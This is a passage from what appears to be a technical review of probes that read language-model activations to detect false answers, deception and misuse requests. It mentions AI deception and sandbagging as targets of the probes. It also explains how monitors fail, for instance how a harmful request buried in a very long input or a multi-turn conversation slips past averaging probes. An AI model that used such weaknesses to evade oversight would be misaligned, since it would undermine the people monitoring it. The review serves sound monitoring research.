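Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations, which measures how each pair of numbers in the activation varies together. Plain cosine similarity is the same formula without Σ, so it gives every dimension equal weight, including the thousands that hardly affect the scores because the activations barely vary along them.

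In the earlier example with true statements at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), the equivalent probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a plain cosine similarity of 0. With equal numbers of true and false statements, every entry of Σ is 1, so the weighted similarity is 1/√(1 × 1) = 1. In the real data, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, while plain cosine similarity explained 56%. Plain cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs, including some with almost perfect transfer. Low cosine similarities like those Azizian and colleagues reported are therefore weak evidence that two tasks share no truth signal.

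The term *a*ᵀ Σ *b* is the covariance between the scores that the two probes give to the same target items, so the whole formula is the correlation between those scores. If *b* classifies the target almost perfectly, a probe whose scores agree with those of *b* will also do well, which makes the close fit less surprising.

The link is even tighter if *b* comes from linear discriminant analysis, a method that adjusts the difference of means for the covariance of the data. Up to a constant factor,

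*b* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*(true) − *μ*(false)), so *a*ᵀ Σ *b* = *a* · (*μ*(true) − *μ*(false)).

The right-hand side is the gap between the transferred probe's average scores for true and false target items. Dividing this gap by the spread of the probe's scores directly measures how well the probe separates the target classes. Ying and colleagues used this fitting method in their simulations, where R² was between 0.957 and 0.999. Their main experiment used logistic regression, for which the identity is only approximate.

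A developer can estimate Σ from unlabelled target activations, but needs labelled target examples to fit *b*. With those labels, the developer could measure the existing probe's AUROC directly. The R² of 0.98 describes pairs of datasets for which the researchers already had both probes, so it is not a forecast for a kind of prompt that nobody has labelled.

A developer with two existing truth probes could do a more limited check without new labels by running both on real prompts and calculating the correlation between their scores. If the correlation is weak, at least one probe is probably unreliable on those prompts. A strong correlation would be harder to interpret, because both probes could be making the same mistakes.

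### Probes for deception

Some researchers train probes on the intention to deceive instead of the truth of a statement. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same true fact as its reply after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. They cut off the last five tokens of the reply so that the remaining words did not show whether the model would finish truthfully. The probe therefore had to learn how the instruction changed the activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on replies that concealed insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately performing poorly on a test). Later work found that such probes also flag harmless fiction and role-play.

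Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They wrote 57 pairs of instructions but tried only three layers in Gemma, all close to or beyond the middle of the model. The 2.7% figure therefore does not contradict the evidence that an early layer can ruin transfer. The percentages do suggest that a developer who already has a reasonable layer should put more effort into the instructions than into collecting different facts.

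No pair of instructions worked well on all ten deception datasets. The original pair gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this choice used the test labels, so the result is optimistic. Probes trained on examples from each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained a much stronger signal than the transferred probes detected.

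Natarajan and colleagues tested whether particular probes really suit particular datasets. They chose the best of 16 specialized probes on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples for each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe beat the original probe on 12 types but ranked among the top three on only eight, which suggests that the probes share part of their signal.

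One failure resembles the problem with expectation-inverted lies. The original probe had an AUROC of only 0.374 on questions whose prompts pressure a model to deny known facts. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, and an airline executive asks about software faults in the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged the truthful reply. The researchers suggest that this probe may respond to answers that break the assigned role, while a probe trained with instructions about overt lies responds more to factual correctness.

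Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained five probes with honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on two new datasets. The best AUROC was 0.992 on AI Liar, which has only 54 examples, and 0.706 on Roleplaying, which has 742.

In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive examples have identical questions and answers, and only the situation described in the system prompt makes an answer a lie. The training data has the same structure. In Roleplaying, the scenario always gives the model a reason to lie, and the honest and deceptive answers differ. A probe that has learned to detect a deceptive situation could therefore do very well on AI Liar while giving similar scores to both answers in Roleplaying. Bajwa and Poesio propose this difference as an explanation.

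Goldowsky-Dill's probe had reached 0.964 on Roleplaying in a 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio consider model size a plausible reason for the gap, but they did not test a larger model. Their choice of layer is another possible cause. They picked layer 12 using the training data, where probes at every layer from 11 to 20 scored almost perfectly, so those scores could not show which layer would transfer best.

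If a probe fails because it relies on features peculiar to its training data, removing those features should help. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on Roleplaying in the same 8-billion-parameter model. They kept the first 100 principal components of the activations, the directions along which the training activations vary most. A language model then read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast between them and rated how likely that contrast was to carry over to other settings. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the top rating twice.

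| Probe | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Roleplaying, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on Roleplaying, 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on Roleplaying, components chosen using target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing components by their descriptions, without any target data, closed 78% of the gap to choosing them with labels on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. On a third target, in which the model confirms or denies the trading, the AUROC was already 0.874, which left little room for improvement. Choosing with labels needed only 8 to 15 components on average. Choosing the components with the largest weights in either the Roleplaying probe or a target probe worked less well overall. The method looks promising, but the evidence comes from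 one model and one training set.

### A general direction or wider coverage

Broad training could help because it finds a signal common to all kinds of truth, or because it adds many separate signals together. Good results on all the training datasets would fit either explanation, as a small example shows.

Suppose an activation has three numbers and each kind of truth uses a different one. True definitions are at (1, 0, 0), true fictional claims at (0, 1, 0) and honest replies to a flattering user at (0, 0, 1). Their false counterparts are at the negatives of these points. A difference-of-means probe trained on equal numbers of all three kinds points along (1, 1, 1) and classifies everything correctly, although the three kinds have no signal in common. If the training data leaves out the replies to a flattering user, the probe points along (1, 1, 0) and gives honest and dishonest replies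 alike a score of 0.

If we add a fourth number that is 1 for everything true and −1 for everything false, a probe trained on definitions and fiction points along (1, 1, 0, 2). It also classifies the flattering replies correctly, with scores of 2 and −2. With ten kinds in training instead of two, the signal specific to each kind would have a weight of 0.2, while the shared signal would keep its weight of 2. This would explain why adding new kinds of training data helps more than adding examples of the same kinds, which doesn't change the relative weights.

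Tests that leave out a whole kind can therefore distinguish the two explanations, and the results suggest a mixture of both. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on tasks missing from the training data rose from about 54% to about 70%, which separate signals alone would not easily explain. But when Azizian and colleagues left out a task, their probes did much worse on it than a probe trained on that task. Training one probe on all seven tasks nearly matched the task-specific probes, but so did adding together the weight vectors of the seven separate probes, as the example without a shared signal predicts. Their six training tasks were much less varied than Liu's 41 datasets, which may be why they found less of a shared signal.

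Attempts to count truth directions also suggest that there is more than one. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, repeatedly fitted a deception probe, removed its direction from the activations and fitted another. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. These numbers probably overstate how many distinct signals there are, because a probe that captures a signal imperfectly leaves some of it for the next probe to detect.

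Ying and colleagues used a similar procedure in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* to separate general directions from specific ones. After they removed the directions that worked across several datasets, new probes could still classify the dataset they were trained on but were near chance on most others. In a mathematical model of the transfer results, most of the truth signal was in directions shared by three to six datasets, and less was in directions common to all or unique to one.

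They also added the directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Most specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but the general direction slightly weakened it. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, as in the example without a shared signal. A monitor could still use such a direction, but only for the kinds of truth included in the sum.

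Yoo and Skapars also chose different components for different targets when they used target labels, and only five components were chosen for more than one of the three targets. More training data can still help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found that non-linear probes trained on 28 varied families of conversations kept improving in new settings as the training set grew. However, they enlarged all the families together, so they did not separate the effect of variety from that of volume.

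The evidence for a partly shared signal is fairly good for plain factual claims. It is much weaker for lies whose label depends on what the user believes or what the prompt demands, and the large gains on those lies have mostly come from training on examples of the same kind of lie. A developer who trains a probe on many datasets should therefore test it on entire kinds of truth and lie that were left out of training, because random held-out examples from every dataset would hide this weakness.

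## Experiments on the model's own answers

A deployed monitor mostly judges text that the model wrote itself. Researchers don't know in advance which of these answers are wrong, so they have to label each one afterward, usually with an automatic method. A probe may score well on these labels by learning quirks of the labeling method or the dataset instead of anything about correctness.

### Five steps away from the training data

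The broadest test so far is ProbeDrift, an evaluation framework that Stacey, Orgad and colleagues presented in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026). They trained more than 2,000 probes, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, to predict how correct the model's answers were. Three of the test datasets, SciQ (school science), TriviaQA (trivia) and CoQA (questions about a passage), have answers averaging about two words. Answers in the other three, PubmedQA (medical research questions) and two sets of news summaries, average about 38 words. Even these are far shorter than the replies in the shared chats that Yan and colleagues collected.

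For each test dataset, the researchers trained probes on five kinds of data, ranging from the same dataset to a single dataset from another task. Every probe had 1,800 training examples, so the amount of data can't explain the differences between them.

The score is the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. To compute it, the researchers discard answers one at a time, starting with those the probe trusts least, and track the average correctness of the answers that remain. The area under that curve is then compared with two reference points, a random order and a perfect one:

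PRR = (area for the probe − area for a random order) / (area for a perfect order − area for a random order).

A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers, and answers are discarded one at a time. A perfect order discards both wrong answers first, so the average correctness of the remaining answers goes from 1/2 to 2/3, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.792. A probe that discards a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one gets 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 1, with a mean of 0.667. A random order averages 0.5. The PRR is the probe's gain over random divided by the perfect order's gain, which is 0.167/0.292, or 0.57. The probe's AUROC on the same four answers is 0.75. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when answers can be partly correct.

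The strongest simple probe was Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network, applied to a middle layer's activations averaged over the answer. Its scores in Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

| Training data | Example for a test on SciQ | PRR, short answers | PRR, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | SciQ | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, both tasks | 200 examples from each of nine datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
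| One dataset, same task | Medical questions | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | Three summarization datasets | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | Summaries of chat messages | 0.32 | 0.04 |

On short answers, the probe's score fell by about a quarter when it was trained on a broad mixture that left out the test dataset, and by about half when the training data was narrower or came from another task. On long answers, the score was close to chance after all of these changes in training data.

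The steps are less clearly ordered than their names suggest. Training on medical questions gave worse results on short answers than training on summaries did, even though the medical questions belong to the same task as the short answers. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their steps mix changes in topic, answer length and difficulty. The differences between the last three rows may also be noise, because the main results use one random seed. When the team repeated part of the experiment with five seeds, the average PRR after training on summaries was 0.22, compared with 0.30 for the original seed. The overall decline remained, but the original figures after a shift may be slightly too high.

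### A baseline that needs no training

A developer can get a measure of confidence without any probe, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer:

p(answer) = Π p(token *i* | question and earlier tokens).

This baseline uses no training data, so a shift between training and deployment can't affect it. In Llama-3.1-8B, its PRR on short answers was 0.57. The middle-layer probe beat it by only 0.06 when trained on the same dataset, and fell well behind after every shift. In Gemma-2-9B, the baseline's PRR was 0.64, higher than the middle-layer probe's 0.58 even without a shift.

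Stacey and colleagues compared 11 probing methods with this baseline. Across two models and four kinds of shift, a probing method beat the baseline in only one of 88 comparisons on short answers, scoring 0.59 to the baseline's 0.57. That method also uses token probability as one of its inputs.

A PRR of 0.35 on a new task is some evidence that a probe generalizes, since chance is 0. But a developer who switched from token probability to that probe would catch fewer errors. Of the earlier studies the team surveyed, 46% had no strong training-free baseline, so their readers could not tell whether the probe added anything.

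*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a similar overlap between probes and the model's own output. On 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from its premises, Qwen3-0.6B always answered "YES", although half of the conclusions were invalid. A linear probe tested on unfamiliar logical structures had an AUROC of 0.96, which suggests that the model contained information missing from its answers. However, the gap between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.89 without any training. The gap was always positive, but it was larger for valid conclusions, and choosing a new threshold for it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. At 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC advantage over the gap shrank to about 0.01.

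Token probability fails on long answers, where its PRR was −0.01 in Llama and −0.10 in Gemma. Length is one cause. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer gets 0.81 and a fifty-token answer gets 0.005, even though the model was equally sure of each token. But correcting for length helped little, and none of the other untrained methods exceeded 0.10 on average. A long answer can also be worded in many ways, so a low probability may reflect the choice of words more than doubt about the facts. After a shift, neither the probe nor token probability is very reliable for replies of the length users usually see.

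### How researchers mark the answers

The results above depend on AlignScore, a small language model trained to check whether one text supports another. Stacey and colleagues also had GPT-5 mark the test answers on a scale from 0 to 1, but kept the same probes, which were trained using AlignScore's marks.

| Answers and marking method | Same dataset | Many other datasets | One, same task | Several, different task | One, different task |
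|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, AlignScore | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short, GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Long, AlignScore | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long, GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The losses are smaller when GPT-5 is the judge. Much of the difference on short answers comes from SciQ, where the PRR of the probe trained on several summarization datasets rose from 0.35 to 0.63. The paper compares probes with token probability under AlignScore and two measures of word overlap, but not under GPT-5, so token probability's lead might be smaller with that judge.

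For long answers, a probe's score can depend heavily on how the answers are marked. On PubmedQA, a probe trained on GPT-5's marks had a PRR of 0.69 on new examples when GPT-5 marked them, and −0.08 when AlignScore did. After training on summaries instead, the two figures were 0.46 and 0.13. The two methods evidently differ in what they count as a correct long answer. For example, AlignScore gave low marks to answers that said only "yes" or "no", so a probe trained on its marks could learn to detect elaboration.

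In a check on 50 pairs from one set of summaries, GPT-5 agreed with the preferences of one of the paper's authors more than AlignScore did (0.52 compared with 0.32), though the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. Some of the near-chance results on long answers may therefore reflect poor marking. But even when GPT-5 does the marking, the scores of the AlignScore-trained probes fall from 0.33 to 0.14 or less on long answers.

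Random marking errors only pull a method's score towards chance. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proved that errors are worse when they depend on something the method also measures. Suppose four answers are all correct, but the marking penalizes length and marks the two longest wrong. A detector that only measures length would then have a perfect AUROC for finding errors, although there are none.

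They tested seven marking methods on four datasets and four models, and found this problem in practice. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap with a reference answer, favours short answers. When answers were marked with ROUGE-L or similar measures, answer length performed about as well as dedicated methods for estimating uncertainty. When a language model marked the answers, length performed worst. Language-model judges also agreed most closely with people on 450 sampled answers, which is a reason to give some weight to the milder losses in ProbeDrift.

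### Which design choices helped

Several choices that barely mattered on familiar data made a large difference when the data shifted. The following PRR values, with answers graded by AlignScore, are averages over two models (Llama and Gemma) and three datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA).

| Probe | Same dataset | Many other datasets | Summarization only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, middle layer, average over the answer | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
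| Same, but last layer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Same, but last token of the answer | 0.57 | About 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Same, but last token before the answer | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Linear probe, fitted step by step | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe, fitted with an exact formula | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The first column alone gives little reason to prefer a middle layer to the last one, or an average over the answer to the final token. The advantage of middle layers held in most of the six models the team checked, but a later layer worked better in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Averaging helped only with the larger shift, where it improved results in all six models, though by only 0.01 in one.

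More elaborate probes did not transfer better. A linear probe did about as well as the small network when the researchers fitted it by adjusting its weights gradually, which tends to avoid extreme weights. It did much worse when they fitted it with an exact formula. That formula can overfit with 1,800 examples and thousands of weights, but penalizing large weights made up only part of the difference. Training on four times as much data also improved transfer only slightly.

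Stacey and colleagues also fitted and tested linear probes on each dataset separately. These probes still performed well, so the earlier probes had missed a usable signal. The researchers conclude that the relation between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to another.

The clearest example comes from a heavily simplified linear model that compresses each activation to two numbers. When it was trained on a mixture of datasets without PubmedQA, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the marks on its training data but −0.07 on PubmedQA, so what it had learned did not transfer. When it was trained on PubmedQA itself, the correlation on new examples was 0.35.

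The model may represent correctness differently for each kind of task, or each refitted probe may learn cues specific to its own dataset. A refitted probe could score well in either case, so it is important to know what cues the labels contain.

### Cues in the answers and questions

Length is the simplest cue. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer and that length alone often matched more sophisticated detectors of false answers. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), 27% of the shortest fifth of one model's responses contained a hallucination, meaning an unsupported or invented claim, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Part of this increase occurs because a longer response has more chances to include a mistake. A probe that detected only length could not separate the long responses that were wrong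 from those that were correct.

The answer's text contains visible cues besides length. Villuri and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to ten features of the text and found that it matched or beat activation probes on new data. They also found that labelling answers with rough automatic rules could create an apparent probe signal that persisted on other data. A labelling rule shared across datasets can therefore make transfer results misleading, in the same way as the shared lie template in *Rift*.

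Question difficulty is another cue a probe can use. In the table of design choices, a probe applied before the answer began still reached a PRR of 0.46 on familiar data. Such a probe might detect that the model lacks the fact, or only that the question is of a kind models often get wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separated these possibilities by comparing answers both across different questions and within the same question. Early in the model's reasoning, activations added little to a baseline that included question difficulty when all questions were compared together. They could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, where difficulty is no help.

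### The task as a shortcut

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found an especially strong cue in RAGTruth, a dataset of 17,790 responses from six models to prompts that supply the relevant information. Human annotators marked the hallucinations. One of the dataset's three tasks is much more prone to errors than the others. The figures below are for ReDeEP, a leading detector based on the model's internal activity, applied to Llama-2 7B.

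| Task | Responses with a hallucination | AUROC of ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a business from structured data | 86% | 0.40 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.64 |
| Summarizing news | 46% | 0.58 |
| All three together | – | 0.73 |

The detector did better on the whole dataset than on any of its parts. Pooling the tasks adds comparisons between responses to different tasks, and a detector can get most of those right by giving every business description a high score. To measure the effect of this alone, Dubanowska and colleagues built a "naive" classifier that flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.71, close to those of ReDeEP and two trained probes (0.70 and 0.71).

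The structured data in these prompts is in JSON, which is full of brackets and quotation marks. A linear probe on Llama-2 7B's last layer identified these prompts with an AUROC of 1.0. Any probe trained on the pooled data could therefore have used this shortcut. This doesn't prove that a given probe did, but it leaves no reason to think that the pooled score measures hallucination detection.

They then tested transfer between the three RAGTruth tasks, and from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Nearly all results were close to chance. In Llama-2 7B, linear probes trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another had AUROCs from 0.45 to 0.56, and the linear probe trained on all of RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.51 on SQuAD, compared with 0.69 for one trained on SQuAD itself. The researchers concluded that general detection of hallucinations on new data is not currently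 achievable.

The transfer tests probably underestimate how well the probes transfer, for two reasons. The team used the layer that had worked best on the pooled data, which may be the best layer for recognising JSON. At that layer, the probes scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task they were trained on, so their scores had little room to drop on other tasks.

The other reason is that the AUROCs reported for the linear probe on SQuAD may have been calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the underlying scores. They are almost identical to the average share of each class that the probe labelled correctly, which is what that calculation would produce. If so, a probe whose scores had all moved to one side of the threshold would appear to be guessing, even if it still ranked the answers well. The low F1 scores in the same results also suggest this, since they are typical of a probe that gives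 nearly everything the same verdict. Neither problem affects the finding about the JSON shortcut.

### Shortcuts inside the language model

A developer can remove the JSON shortcut by reporting each task separately or balancing the labels. Those remedies don't work if the language model relies on a misleading association. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and trained small language models on descriptions of 10,000 of them. To control how strongly surnames predicted attributes, they let the surname determine an attribute with probability ρ and chose the attribute at random otherwise.

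The researchers then asked the model for the birthplaces of people from the training data, and of new people created by changing their middle names. Any answer about a new person counted as a hallucination. The model had no basis for such an answer when ρ was 0, but when ρ was 0.9 it confidently gave the birthplace suggested by the surname. As ρ rose, linear probes, token probabilities and most other methods became much worse at detecting these hallucinations. The same happened when the researchers added the invented facts to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

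Each value of ρ requires a different language model and therefore a new probe, so the decline is not a failure of transfer. Cheang and colleagues found something similar with real questions, where even refitted probes performed poorly on wrong answers that came from a strong association with the subject.

Wang and colleagues looked for the effect in larger models using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. One question asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. By the Wikipedia measure, the phrase "computer scientist" is linked about eight times as strongly to the wrong society as to the right one.

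In GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, all the detectors, including linear probes, did worse as this overlap rose, and most were barely better than guessing on the fifth of questions with the most overlap. This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiment because high-overlap questions may differ from the others in many ways. It does suggest that a probe will be least useful for the errors users are least likely to notice, since a wrong answer that fits a familiar association also sounds right to a person.

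### Labels that cancel out the shortcuts

Bhandari and colleagues address the problem of cues in the labels most directly. They add "True" or "False" after the model's answer, and their probe uses the activation at that word to predict whether it describes the answer correctly. There are four possible cases, because the answer can be correct or incorrect and the added word can be "True" or "False".

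| Model's answer | Word added | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "True" | 1 |
| Correct | "False" | 0 |
| Wrong | "True" | 0 |
| Wrong | "False" | 1 |

Suppose the model answers a question correctly in three words. That answer appears once with "True" and label 1, and once with "False" and label 0. Because every answer appears with both labels, the probe can't predict the label from the answer's length, style or topic, or from the question's difficulty. It can't predict the label from the added word alone either, because the researchers used equal numbers of all four combinations of word and label. To do better than chance, the probe has to combine the word with something about the answer.

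They trained small neural networks on TriviaQA in this way and compared them with networks trained on ordinary correct-or-wrong labels at the last token of the answer. For tests on new data, they used HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. Each cell below lists the AUROC of the four-case probe, then that of the ordinary probe.

| Model | TriviaQA (familiar) | HaluEval (new) | PopQA (new) |
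|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

The four-case probe outperformed the ordinary probe on five of the six tests on new data. The results for Gemma and Llama are the most persuasive because the ordinary probe did better on TriviaQA and worse on the new data, as expected if it had learned cues specific to TriviaQA. In Qwen, the ordinary probe was already much weaker on TriviaQA, so its worse result on HaluEval is weak evidence that it relied on shortcuts.

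PopQA has a marking problem that may affect both probes. Its obscure names often led the models to ask which person the user meant. These requests made up 22% of Llama's sampled responses and 16% of Qwen's, and the automatic marking counted them as wrong. They were rare in TriviaQA, so the probes were trained on few clarification requests labelled as errors.

The balancing also leaves one loophole. Suppose short answers are correct 70% of the time and long ones are wrong 70% of the time. Neither length nor the added word predicts the label alone, but a rule that predicts 1 for a short answer with "True" or a long answer with "False", and 0 otherwise, is right 70% of the time. A linear probe can't apply this rule to separate signals for length and the added word, but a neural network can. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks might use a rule like this. The networks beat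 the best linear probe by 0.05 to 0.10 on TriviaQA, but this gap fits the loophole as well as it fits their own explanation, that correctness is not encoded along a single line.

Researchers could easily check for the loophole by selecting test answers so that right and wrong ones have the same lengths, then seeing whether the network keeps its advantage. The existing tests keep at most one right and one wrong answer per question, which controls for much of the difficulty but not for length.

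The comparison also changes both the labels and the token that the probe reads, so some or all of the gain could come from the reading position. The added word comes after the answer and may lead the model to evaluate it, much as a closing question about lies improved transfer in Ichmoukhamedov and Martens's experiment. Training an ordinary correct-or-wrong probe at the added word would show how much the position contributes, and the researchers who made the comparison name this as a next step.

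The finished probe clearly depends on which token it is applied to. When the team applied the four-case networks to the last token of the answer, with no word added, the AUROC was 0.70 in Gemma but indistinguishable from chance in Llama and Qwen. The failures are not surprising, because the networks had been trained to detect whether an added word matches an answer, and here there was no such word. A monitor using this method would have to add the word to every answer and run the model slightly further, which would take a little more compute.

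All three models have 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the answers are short replies to trivia questions. The best AUROC on new data, 0.74, is too low for a monitor that must raise few false alarms. The experiment also lacks a token-probability baseline, which beat nearly every probe on short answers in ProbeDrift. The method does give developers an easy way to remove the most obvious cues from a single training set, whereas joint training needs many labelled datasets. Nobody has yet tested the method on long replies that contain many claims.

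## Evidence from probes run on real user traffic

None of the truth-probe studies discussed so far ran a probe on logged user conversations with a product. They used template sentences, benchmark questions, scripted role-play and short trivia answers. A company may have tested one on real traffic privately, and a small published test may exist, but nobody has established how well truth probes work there.

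Labeling real conversations is a bigger obstacle than finding them. Public collections such as ShareChat contain plenty, but someone would have to check every claim in the models' long replies. A test of lie detection would also need evidence of what the model believed. Outside researchers also can't read the activations of most commercial models.

The closest evidence comes from probes that detect things other than truth, mainly requests for help with cyberattacks and conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. These probes use the same kind of activations as truth probes and have to combine them over the same long inputs, so their problems with length and false alarms probably apply to truth probes too. Their detection rates may not carry over, because a harmful request is usually visible in the text, while a false answer can look exactly like a true one.

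### A misuse probe for Gemini

Google DeepMind published the most detailed account, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, in January 2026. Its researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts asking for help with cyberattacks, and the findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in its products.

The training set was small and consisted almost entirely of short prompts: 1,928 harmful requests, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 harmful conversations of several turns. Some of the harmless prompts were real traffic from one Google service. The test set used only coding prompts, taken from a different service's traffic. To test long inputs, the team surrounded a request with code from public repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

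Real users supplied only harmless prompts. Security experts chose the short harmful requests, and the team generated the harmful conversations artificially. The false positive rates on short prompts are some evidence about real traffic, but the miss rates were measured on requests that the researchers expected to see.

The team set each probe's threshold on separate validation data, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed request.

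| Classifier | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, several turns | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 1.7% |
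| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The first two probes did reasonably well on short requests but missed nearly all the long ones. Testing them only on short prompts would not have revealed this.

### Why averaging hides a short passage

The linear probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose it gives each token of a harmful request a score of 4 and each token of ordinary code a score of −2, with an alarm threshold of 0. A 500-token request on its own has an average of 4 and sets off the alarm. If the same request appears in an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is

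(500 × 4 + 899,500 × (−2)) / 900,000 ≈ −1.997.

An input with no harmful request would average −2. Lowering the threshold to a point between the two values would not help in practice, because collections of code differ from each other by far more than 0.003.

An attention probe takes a weighted average instead, and it learns which tokens deserve more weight:

score = Σ *a*ᵢ *v*ᵢ / Σ *a*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *a*ᵢ its weight. This delays the problem without removing it. Suppose the probe has learned to give harmful tokens 100 times the weight of ordinary ones. In a prompt of 5,000 tokens, a 500-token request then has 92% of the total weight, and the score is about 3.5. In the input of 900,000 tokens it has only 5% of the weight, and the score falls to about −1.7. Nothing in the short training prompts gave the probe a reason to learn a more extreme weighting.

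Using the highest token score instead of an average avoids dilution, but each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens sets off a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. One probe in the Gemini experiments showed this trade-off. It was trained with attention weights and then switched to maximum scores, and it missed none of the long harmful requests but flagged 44% of the long harmless inputs.

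For further tests, the team selected a compromise design that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Averaging reduces the effect of a single odd token, while a harmful passage longer than ten tokens fills at least one window and keeps its full score.

Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the training resources. The main difficulty is memory. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a single layer's activations for a million tokens take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a full training set does not fit on the chips and the software has to keep moving data in and out. The ten-token design and the one from the automated search used no long training inputs and had overall weighted error rates of 2.64% and 2.53%, close to the 2.38% for the attention probe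 trained on long inputs, though the error bars are wide.

None of the designs in the table fixed the probes' poor performance on multi-turn conversations. The best probe missed about a quarter of the harmful conversations, roughly twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when given the conversation and asked whether it was harmful. This failure may matter more for truth probes than the failure on million-token inputs, because multi-turn conversations are part of ordinary use.

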